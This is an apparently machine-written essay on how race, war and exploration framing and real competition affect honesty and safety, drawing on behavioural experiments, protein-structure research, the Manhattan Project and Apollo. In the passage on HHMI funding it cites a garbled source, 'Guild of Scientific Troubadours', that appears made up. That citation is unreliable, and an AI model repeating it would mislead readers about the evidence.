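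The conflict is smaller than it looks, because both results are compatible with no effect. For messages that credited only the company, List and Momeni found that cheating rose by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 9. In the website experiment, the comparable message about donations reduced skipping by 3.2 points, with a margin from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 1. Telling staff that their company does good probably changes their honesty very little, but telling them that they deserve the credit may make them slightly less honest.

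The phrase "on behalf of all workers" was a form of credit with no further request attached, as when a director tells her engineers that they are already saving lives. Neither group of researchers tested a message about what workers still owed to others.

Burbano and Chiles told some workers that the company would review 5% of tasks for quality. This reduced false bonus claims, but messages about values then had little further effect. Workers who read the warning were also less likely to agree that the employer trusted them (72.3% compared with 78.1%). If the same happens in laboratories, closely monitored staff may pay little attention to speeches about shared purpose.

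Workers with an approval rating of at least 99% from earlier employers were about 12 points less likely to skip a website, a difference several times larger than the effect of any message. The messages mainly affected the third of workers whose characteristics predicted the most misconduct. As with the soldiers in Mumpower's experiment, people who already work carefully seem to gain little from better wording.

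### Cheating for the organisation

Workers in these experiments cheated their employer, whereas an engineer who hides a leaking seal might think she is helping her employer by letting it sell the pump on time. A message that makes staff more loyal could reduce cheating against the employer but increase dishonesty meant to help it. Researchers who counted only missing voicemails would see the improvement and miss the increase in the other kind of dishonesty.

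Burbano and Chiles limit their argument to misconduct that harms the organisation, and cite Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell among the researchers who have studied misconduct meant to help it. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Umphress and her coauthors surveyed employees about whether they would, for example, exaggerate the quality of their company's products or withhold negative information from customers if it helped the company. Employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to do so, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

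The surveys recorded only what people said they would do, and strong identification with an employer may come from years of good treatment rather than from a speech. Even so, they suggest that an appeal to loyalty becomes dangerous when it asks people to return a favour, as when a director says that the company has stood by its engineers and now needs them to stand by it in the war with its rival. An engineer who agrees could work honest hours, report her own mistakes on the timesheet, and still leave the seal out of the test summary.

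Loyalty to patients might stop her, as research on whistleblowers' conflicting loyalties suggests. But when a company describes itself as the patients' best hope, loyalty to patients is hard to separate from loyalty to the company. Its engineers may come to believe that anything that delays the company harms patients, even a true report about a leaking seal.

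## Experiments and data on real competition

Some of the harm that critics blame on race language may come from real competition. Researchers have studied how competition affects people in games, sport and science, and their results help show how much corner-cutting would continue if directors stopped using the word "race".

### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

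Only a player who won or tied risked a setback for having chosen Unsafe. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything earned in the race.

The table shows how many points a player could expect from a race of average length (nine rounds) if each player made the same choice in every round.

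| Own choice | Other's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk was 10%, Unsafe was the better choice whatever the other player did. When it was 60% or 90%, a player did best by matching the opponent, as in the earlier coordination game between two laboratories. Players could also choose Safe in some rounds and Unsafe in others. Against someone who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group. Even a fairly careful player therefore had a reason to choose Unsafe once.

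Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe an average of 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

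The figure for the 10% group was higher, at 64.0%, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the two groups' figures did not differ significantly.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In another analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. But strangers paired at random have little reason to start out alike, so players in the riskier pairs had probably influenced each other early on.

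The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe significantly less often in only one of four analyses, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. The effect may still be real. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who like unsafe moves, which could hide a tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind.

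Every participant faced a rival and read the same description of a race for supremacy against a competitor, so the experiment does not test the effect of wording or of competition itself. In the 60% and 90% groups, the best choice depended on what the other player would do, and the name of a game has changed how people play in such situations. The word "race" may have led players to expect unsafe moves from their rivals and to make them first, but only a comparison with a group given different instructions could show this.

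A setback also hurt only the player. The pump engineer could be more careful than these players because patients are at risk, or less careful because somebody else would suffer the consequences.

### Forty-five experiments on competition and morality

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) compared people who competed with people who did not. Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs at the same time. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, about 400 to each.

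In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and received £0.10 for each. Those in the competition group could earn another £0.70 by reporting more than somebody else, so they had more to gain by lying. In another design, participants moved sliders on a screen, in some cases competing for a £10 prize. They then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the effect of the essays on fairness and loyalty. But the effect varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten such designs.

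Ten of the designs offered no money for winning. One of these gave participants symbolic medals for their rank in a group of four, much as a director might praise the fastest team but pay everyone the same. The effects of designs with and without prize money did not differ significantly, although there were too few designs to rule out a real difference. If a contest for medals affects people as much as a contest for money, a leader could create some of the effects of competition by announcing rankings.

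These results are also a reason to be cautious about the experiments on wording, most of which used a single design. Huber and colleagues calculated that a single experiment of their usual size, picked at random from the 45, could plausibly have found anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. The experiments on chief executives who declare war had smaller samples. Researchers who tested the same idea with different tasks might well reach the opposite conclusion.

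Competition may still be harmful in research laboratories, even though the average effect in the experiments was small. Participants competed for a few minutes against people they would never meet, usually for small sums. Most experiments measured lying or generosity, and none had participants decide whether to test a product for longer.

### Contestants who trail and opponents with a history

Experiments on tournaments are more directly about risk. In those that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often take more risk when it could improve their rank, when they have little chance of winning otherwise, and when the winner takes most of the prize. The results also vary with people's earlier wins and losses and the contest's rules.

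Sport offers examples with larger rewards. Professional weightlifters must announce each weight before attempting it. In a 2012 study, the economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found that lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. This supports the idea that trailing encourages risk, but only for people close enough to catch up.

The weightlifters could see their own rank, but engineers often learn theirs from the director, who may be guessing and can choose whether to say that the rival is four months behind or about to overtake them. Either statement could matter more than the metaphor the director uses.

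Rivalry differs from ordinary competition because it depends on the competitors' history with each other as well as on the prize. In 2018, Christopher To, Gavin Kilduff and colleagues reported that American football teams took more gambles against their traditional rivals than against other opponents, such as trying to keep the ball when teams would usually kick it away. Kilduff and other colleagues had earlier found that people were more willing to deceive rivals than ordinary competitors.

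Games against rivals may also matter more for the league table, so the football results do not completely separate the effect of history from the effect of rewards. They still suggest that people who face similar rewards will take different risks depending on how they feel about the opponent, as the race model's enmity term implies. A director could encourage such feelings with stories about the other company's insults and stolen engineers, but rivalries in sport build up over many seasons, and one speech is unlikely to create one.

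### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence on competition among researchers comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams may work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. One measure is the finest detail the experimental data can resolve, which a researcher cannot easily exaggerate.

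Hill and Stein expected the most important proteins to attract the most competition. They measured importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts that researchers knew before they began. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to complete the more important structures. Researchers finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

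Hill and Stein tested whether the gap in quality arose because important proteins are harder to work with. When they adjusted for the size of the molecules, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about 10%. They also used structural genomics groups as a comparison, since these have less reason to race. These groups are publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers.

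Important structures were also lower in quality among the structural genomics groups, but the gap was much smaller. If that smaller gap reflects difficulty, Hill and Stein can subtract it to find the effect of competition. By that calculation, competition made researchers finish important structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect may be larger, because the structural genomics groups probably compete a little too.

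However, these groups also describe their work differently. The Structural Genomics Consortium, for example, says it aims "to advance science" with less influence from personal or commercial gain. Its scientists have a different mission statement as well as different rewards, so the comparison measures the effect of both together.

Another of Hill and Stein's comparisons better separates the effect of competition from the effect of talking about races. Among structures from the same senior scientist, the important ones were still of lower quality, with about three-quarters of the original gap remaining. A scientist who always talks about races does so on important and unimportant projects alike, so that habit can't explain the difference. She may talk more urgently about the important ones, but probably because of the competition.

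Later teams made up for most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, usually from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Researchers can replace a poor structure in an archive with a better one, but surgeons can't replace a leaking pump as easily, and the leak may kill the patient.

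The reward for coming first was also smaller than talk of races suggests. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, which was still most of what they could have expected from winning. A director in this field who told her staff that only the winner counts would give them a reason to rush that the evidence doesn't support.

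### Telling scientists that they have a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with hypothetical competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing (a chance of more than 90%), and others that this was unlikely (less than 10%).

The biologists who imagined a rival planned to submit their paper after 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code, with a score 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. The drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. The results were similar in most of the ten fields covered by a larger survey of 8,237 researchers.

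Scientists under pressure may save time mainly by working longer hours and dropping less important parts of the project. They may also be reluctant to admit, even in an anonymous survey, that they would skip a check. The lower quality of the important structures in the archive makes the second explanation more plausible. Only about one in ten of the biologists Hill and Stein contacted completed the survey, and those who did may care more than most about careful work.

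This experiment matters for the question of race language because the researchers changed only a few words, although those words were a factual claim and not a metaphor. "We're in a race" is a similar claim, since it implies that there is a competitor. The director's speech could shorten the pump engineers' schedule considerably if they did not know about the rival company, but they would learn little from it if they already read about the rival every week in the trade press.

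### Competition and secrecy

In the seventeenth century, Galileo and Robert Hooke announced discoveries as anagrams so that they could later prove they had been first without helping rivals in the meantime. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) used surveys conducted about 30 years apart to test whether secrecy had grown among experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists.

Scientists had become more secretive by 1998, particularly in biology. Only 13% of the experimental biologists surveyed that year felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. Of the factors that Hong and Walsh examined, the fear that another scientist would publish first was most closely related to secrecy. Scientists with industry funding were more secretive, while those who collaborated with industry were less so. Patenting was associated with greater secrecy among mathematicians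 and physicists, but not among biologists.

Fear of losing a race could make scientists secretive, but the surveys can't establish this. Secrecy could also increase the fear, since scientists who keep to themselves hear less about what others are doing and may worry more. Fear also depends on how much competition scientists think they face, so a laboratory head who keeps warning about rivals could increase it even if few rivals exist.

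It is even harder to say why secrecy grew over the period, because the language of science policy and the rewards changed together. Hong and Walsh cite an argument that American policy moved away from the Cold War and wars on disease and towards helping the country compete economically. In 1980, the Bayh-Dole Act made it easier for universities to own and license inventions that came from federally funded research. Patents issued to universities rose from 434 in 1983 to 3,259 in 2003. Scientists could have become more secretive because of the talk of competitiveness, because they had much more to sell, or both.

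### Funding that lets scientists explore

Exploration, like competition, can be a real condition of the work as well as a word for it. A director can call her engineers explorers and still punish them for a failed test, or she can pay for exploration without mentioning it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines what happens when funding allows scientists to explore.

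One study compared two sources of money for American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerated early failure, rewarded long-term success and let scientists change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, reviewed grants on shorter cycles and required scientists to specify results in advance, and a scientist whose project failed could expect trouble renewing the grant. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the study tracked the work of 73 scientists who received HHMI support between 1993 and 1995, following them through 2006.

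The HHMI scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar earlier achievements. They also moved into new lines of research, which suggests they used their freedom to explore. Azoulay and colleagues compared how each group's output changed over time, so a constant difference in talent would not explain the result.

But HHMI picks people it expects to do well, and it may be good at spotting scientists about to make a breakthrough. Its support also brings prestige, which attracts talented students and collaborators. Nintil's *hhmi and nih*, a blog post on the research, describes the effect as huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that HHMI supports a narrow elite. The same terms might do less for ordinary laboratories.

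The HHMI scientists may also have heard more talk of exploration than the others. But an NIH-funded scientist who heard the same talk would still have needed results before the next review.

Azoulay and colleagues measured discoveries, not safety. For a biologist, an early failure usually means an idea that didn't work, and tolerating it costs money. Tolerating a failed pump test is similar, and should make engineers more willing to report one. Tolerating failure in patients is different, so a laboratory that copied HHMI's approach would need to specify which failures it would accept.

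### How wording compares with competition

Real competition does not always influence people more than wording does, though the effects can be compared only roughly because the researchers measured different things. In structural biology, competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, while most of the experiments that changed only a metaphor found much smaller effects or none. But competition changed moral behaviour by less than 0.1 standard deviations in the 45 online experiments, while calling a game "Wall Street" instead of "Community" cut cooperation by about half.

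Competition seems to do the most damage when careers depend on it for years, as they do in structural biology and in most companies that race to sell a product. Wording seems to matter most when people are unsure what others will do, and less once they know their rivals and their bonuses. A director who stopped saying "race" but kept the same deadlines and rewards would probably prevent only a small part of the corner-cutting in her laboratory. She might achieve more by describing accurately how close the rival is and what the laboratory would lose by coming second.

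None of these researchers varied both the words and the competition. Someone could do so with Fernández Domingos and Han's game. Half the players would compete for the 100-point prize, and the other half would earn a similar amount for their own progress, with no opponent. Within each half, some players would read that they were in a race, some would read that they were exploring unknown territory, and some would read a neutral description of the task. The experimenter could also give each player an assistant who notices a fault and must decide whether to mention it, which would measure willingness to speak up as well as risk tolerance.

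The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between race and neutral wording. Testing whether race talk does more harm when there is a real rival would take about four times as many people, because it means comparing two differences. The answer would be useful to directors, because if race talk changes behaviour only when a rival exists, those with the closest competitors have the most reason to avoid it.

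## War and race projects: the atomic bomb and Apollo

In both the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon, one part of the situation changed while the work went on. The Manhattan Project's rival, Germany, turned out not to be racing. During Apollo, a fire changed how people worked, but the race and its deadline remained. Leaders still hold up both projects as models, and some staff at AI laboratories compare themselves to the scientists of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

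### A race that few workers knew about

Fear of a German bomb drew many physicists into the Manhattan Project. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that they thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a bomb. Richard Feynman, then a doctoral student at Princeton, at first refused to join. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he describes going back to his thesis for a few minutes, then changing his mind because he was frightened that the Germans might succeed first.

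Most workers were told much less. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, allowed people to know only what their own task required and to discuss it only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Recruiters told one Princeton student that Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that enriched uranium, had a "very important war project", but would not say what it was. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, the student remembers searching chemistry journals that night and finding an account of atomic fission.

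The physicists were in a race, while much of the workforce knew only that it was helping with the war. If people at Oak Ridge never heard the work called a race, that language can't explain how carefully they worked. Groves wanted as little as possible written down, and in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum he called paper a security hazard. As a result, much of the evidence about what leaders told their staff comes from people's memories.

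### Secrecy and openness in the same war

Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, both wanted to win the war, but they disagreed about whether sharing information would help. Groves's rule fits the theory that a war on a rival should increase secrecy inside a laboratory as well as outside it. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists discussed the project's problems, arguing that they could not solve the hardest ones otherwise.

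The disagreement mattered for safety. Enough uranium in one place starts a chain reaction that gives off deadly radiation, and water greatly reduces the amount needed because it slows the neutrons down. Feynman recounts that officials at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required but did not know about the effect of water. Workers were unknowingly moving dangerous uranium solutions around the plant until a visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to help with safety, a short assignment that the National Park Service also records. He argued that workers could not obey safety rules they did not understand, and the officers agreed to let him explain.

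In this case secrecy had created the hazard, and the officers relaxed it during the war without anyone describing the war differently. A pump laboratory could have the same problem. If the director keeps the motor's test results from the engineer who works on the seals, the engineer can't tell whether heat from the motor caused a leak.

Feynman also tells of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for. Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, and Feynman gave a lecture on the project's purpose. The soldiers had taken nine months to solve three problems, but after the lecture they solved nine in three months, working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. The story supports the idea that mission framing motivates people, though practice and the new methods may account for some of the gain. Feynman, who loved a good story,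 told it about thirty years later. He describes how much faster the soldiers worked but doesn't say whether they made fewer mistakes.

### When the rival dropped out

Rotblat notes that Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project by 1942. American investigators found strong evidence of this in papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. If the race against Germany had been the main reason scientists stayed on the project, many would probably have left once they knew.

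Rotblat left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. Four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, he explained why he thought others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, which they wanted to find out before debating how to use the bomb. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and left the decision to others.

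The original reason for the race had gone, and behaviour barely changed. However, the war with Japan continued and gave people a new reason to finish. Many staff may also not have known what the investigators had found. Rotblat's later campaigning against nuclear weapons may have influenced his explanation of his colleagues' motives, but Feynman gives a similar account of himself. He says he started for a good reason, and then the excitement of the work kept him from thinking about that reason again.

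In both accounts, curiosity, which is an explorer's motive, helped keep people building a weapon. Calling research an exploration might therefore make staff more interested in a surprising test result but less willing to stop the project. The scientists also had little time to reconsider. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, recalls in *Meeting and working with Richard Feynman at Los Alamos* that he felt constantly urged to work harder, even though people already worked six days a week.

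Because of secrecy, few people knew that Rotblat had left in protest. After he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the accusation was false, but he still had to promise not to tell anyone his real reason for going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues with similar doubts could not learn from his departure that he shared them.

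Groves may have had another rival in mind all along. Rotblat remembers him saying over dinner in March 1944, though not in these exact words, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat understood him correctly, the scientists were working on the bomb because of Germany and Groves because of the Soviets, so Germany's failure to build one removed only the scientists' reason for haste.

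### Protest in Chicago

Organised dissent came later, mostly from the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan could start a nuclear arms race. Its report proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms for surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

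The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work by then, while Los Alamos was rushing to prepare the first test. Both laboratories were working in the same war, so the difference in workload may explain why more scientists protested in Chicago. Szilard's unusually persistent campaigning may be another reason.

Szilard also sent the petition to the physicist Edward Teller at Los Alamos. Teller spoke to Oppenheimer, decided not to circulate it, and later regretted being so easily persuaded. Los Alamos, despite its open colloquium, therefore produced less organised dissent about the use of the bomb than Chicago did. People can argue freely about technical faults and still hesitate to question the project itself, so a director whose engineers discuss every fault should not assume they would also tell her to abandon the project.

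### Two deaths after the surrender

The best-known accidents at Los Alamos happened after the war. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the core, and the radiation killed him 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died from the radiation nine days later.

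Wartime urgency alone can't explain these deaths. Daghlian's accident is the weaker evidence, because it happened only a week after the war ended, too soon for a laboratory to change its habits. Slotin still relied on a screwdriver after nine months of peace and the warning of a colleague's death. But those habits may have formed during the war, and Los Alamos still had a deadline because it was preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific in July 1946. Two accidents are also too few to show whether the work became safer or more dangerous when the war ended.

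After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing criticality experiments by hand and built remote-controlled equipment. The equipment protected people from a slip of the hand, whatever they believed about the project.

### How NASA described the Moon landing

Apollo offers better evidence about what leaders said, because they said much of it in public. *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon* (Carton, 2018) uses speeches, memos and interviews to study how President Kennedy and NASA's managers connected daily tasks to the agency's purpose.

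NASA began with three broad aims: better space technology, American preeminence in space, and the advancement of science. By Carton's account, Kennedy made science the single aim in early 1961. He then shifted attention to a concrete goal, landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and divided the path to it into three programmes, Mercury, Gemini and Apollo. He linked the goal to the aim by speaking as if knowledge and peace were to be found on the Moon.

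Apollo employees came to describe their own jobs as landing people on the Moon. Charlie Mars, an electrical engineer, recalled thinking "We're putting a man on the Moon!" and not wanting to go home at night. The janitor quoted in Carton's title probably never said the line, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review calls apocryphal, but Carton found similar remarks from real staff, including secretaries.

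Carton studied how meaningful people found their work, not how safely they did it, and his findings could mean that the Moon goal made people either more or less careful. In 1961 Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for crewed flight, described staff who took too much pride in their craft to compromise on quality. But Carton concludes that leaders should stress only a few milestones, because thousands of small steps make people lose sight of the goal. Safety often depends on those small steps. A technician who thinks of himself as putting a man on the Moon might check a wire twice, or he might find the wire too dull to check carefully.

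Kennedy was less interested in science than his speeches implied. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes a recorded meeting in November 1962 at which he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space". He supported the programme because the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two political systems. According to a transcription quoted by the Foresight Institute, he called it "in a sense, a race".

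Staff heard the speeches, not the recording, so the speeches could still have had the effect Carton describes. But staff also knew about the rivalry with the Soviet Union, which Carton acknowledges helped to unite them. His study can't separate the effect of the exploration frame from that of the real race. The race was also less close than it seemed. At the time of the meeting, the Soviet Union had not yet committed to a Moon landing, and the Americans had no solid evidence that it was working on one.

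Webb expected Kennedy's words to change the pressure on NASA. He resisted a public statement that Apollo was the agency's top priority because he thought contractors would use it against him when they negotiated over money and staff. He also worried that work on uncrewed probes and rockets would suffer, even though Apollo needed the knowledge NASA would gain from it.

Kennedy's deadline had a more visible effect than any metaphor. In September 1963 George Mueller, the new head of crewed flight, calculated that the first landing might slip to 1971. He cut the planned number of uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V rocket from six to three, and NASA flew only two. This saved time, and it worked. The deadline was also a few words in a speech, but it was a public promise that managers had to keep. A director who tells the press when her pump will go on sale may affect the testing more than one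 who only calls the work a race.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at above normal pressure and a lot of flammable material. The fire raised the pressure so quickly that the crew could not open the hatch.

NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, from the board that reviewed the accident, lists signs of haste. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out. Test staff received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the rehearsal and four more pages the next morning. The board found that the revisions came too late for staff to become familiar with them, but did not think the revisions had contributed to the fire.

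Poor design or workmanship and overconfidence explain the Apollo 204 fire at least as plausibly as haste does, though the writer Erik Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety. Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, told Time that North American had not always shown enough dedication to design or workmanship. A Senate committee, in an excerpt reprinted as NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, blamed overconfidence after a long run of successful tests with pure oxygen. That fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people take a lucky outcome as evidence of good management. A slower schedule would have prevented the fire only if somebody had used the extra time to question those successes.

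Exploration talk may have made the astronauts more willing to accept danger. Grissom said in an interview a few weeks before he died, "The conquest of space is worth the risk of life." But the organisations running the rehearsal did not knowingly accept danger in exchange for speed. They had not identified the rehearsal as hazardous, so they had no emergency teams standing by and no procedure for a fire inside the cabin.

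Some people did speak up. Apollo Explorer's copy of the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo* reports that a General Electric executive, Hilliard Paige, warned the manager of the spacecraft programme about fires on the ground in September 1966. Three weeks before the accident, NASA's medical director complained that hazardous materials were harder to remove from Apollo than from earlier spacecraft. Both men raised their concerns with people who could act, but the rehearsal went ahead, so making staff more willing to speak would not have been enough.

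Less senior people took a greater risk by complaining. Thomas Baron, an inspector for North American, recorded poor workmanship and broken safety rules, told his superiors and then leaked his notes to reporters. The company dismissed him on 5 January 1967. Some of its officials later told Congress that about half of his charges were well founded. But he had mixed his own observations with rumour, and a colleague he named as a source denied knowing the cause of the fire. Information was also poorly shared at the top. When a senator asked about an earlier critical report on North American, Webb at first denied that it existed.

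### Safer work with the same deadline

NASA changed a great deal after the fire, as Apollo Explorer and NASA's *Safety*, a description of the redesigned spacecraft, record.

| | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch | Two parts, which the crew could not open against the pressure | One part, which opened outward in five seconds |
| Cabin air on the launch pad | Pure oxygen | 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen |
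| Cloth in the cabin | Included nylon, which burns | Materials chosen after more than 3,000 laboratory tests |
| Changes to the spacecraft | Many late changes, some missing from the records | A strict board met weekly to review proposed changes |
| Safety offices | Less direct contact with senior managers | Direct responsibility to the top of each NASA centre |

The changes delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months and added an estimated $410 million in direct costs. NASA kept Kennedy's deadline and met it in July 1969. According to Apollo Explorer, the project was even more hurried in late 1967 than before the fire, but managers also paid more attention to the crew's safety. So an organisation can become safer without abandoning the race or describing it differently.

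The pressure did ease somewhat, though, and NASA's engineers had more room to be careful than the fixed deadline suggests. Seamans told Mueller to scrap all official schedules for crewed flights. The old schedule had allowed for a landing before the end of 1968, so NASA could lose a year and still meet the deadline. In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his new spacecraft crashed, which forced the Soviet programme to reassess its work too.

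Apollo also had managers who objected to haste. In 1967 officials at NASA headquarters thought the fourth crewed flight might land on the Moon. The centre in Houston considered this unrealistic, and Christopher Kraft, its head of flight operations, warned against trying to land on the first flight to leave Earth's gravity. NASA flew four crewed missions before the landing, two of them to the Moon and back. People probably gave and heeded such warnings more readily because they remembered the Apollo 1 fire.

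Los Alamos responded to Daghlian's death much less thoroughly than NASA responded to the Apollo 1 fire. The following year, Slotin was still using a hand-held screwdriver in the criticality experiment that killed him. One possible reason for the difference is that Congress and the press were watching NASA, while the bomb laboratory worked in secret. The two organisations differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

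### Hindsight and famous projects

Old warnings look clearer after an accident than they did at the time, and Paige's letter stands out now because there was a fire. Managers on a project that size must also have received many warnings about things that never happened, and nobody has reason to collect those. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said he would not have been afraid to enter the spacecraft that day. The board cautioned in NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* that it had described the programme's deficiencies and not the programme as a whole.

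Success distorts memories in the other direction. Carton notes that employees who had bad experiences may be hard to find because NASA reached the Moon, and he relied heavily on later recollections to infer causes. Mars's memory of not wanting to go home at night sounds inspiring because the landing succeeded. If the crew had died, an investigator might have quoted the same words as evidence of exhaustion.

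Historians also study these two projects because they succeeded on an enormous scale. Germany's bomb project was part of the same war and came to almost nothing, so war alone does not make scientists race. Other laboratories must have used similar slogans without a triumph or a disaster. To find out whether talk of wars and races makes accidents more likely, a historian would have to choose projects by what their leaders said at the start, without looking at how they ended, and count the accidents in all of them.

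## Exploration, routine operation and cost slogans: the Shuttle, the Mars probes and the Titan submersible

Official investigators examined the losses of the Space Shuttles Challenger and Columbia, two Mars probes and the Titan submersible. They questioned many of the people involved, some under oath, and collected memos from before the losses. Their reports help show when leaders adopted a label and what their organisations did next. Where the reports attribute those actions to the label, this is often the investigators' inference.

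### Why NASA called the Shuttle operational

NASA first flew the Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft, in April 1981. On 4 July 1982, at the end of the fourth flight, President Reagan declared that from the next flight on it would be "fully operational" and provide "economical and routine access to space". According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003), the Shuttle was declared operational so early because NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as a development project, and because NASA was competing with the European rocket Ariane to launch commercial satellites.

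Both reasons concerned people outside NASA. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's spaceflight programme after the Challenger accident, didn't think the word had "fooled anybody within the program". He called it a signal that NASA should not have sent to the public, in remarks that appear in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

Even if Truly was right, using the word committed NASA to flying the Shuttle often, and staff had to meet that commitment. By 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or longer. Spares were so scarce that, of the about 300 parts Challenger needed, technicians took 45 from other Shuttles.

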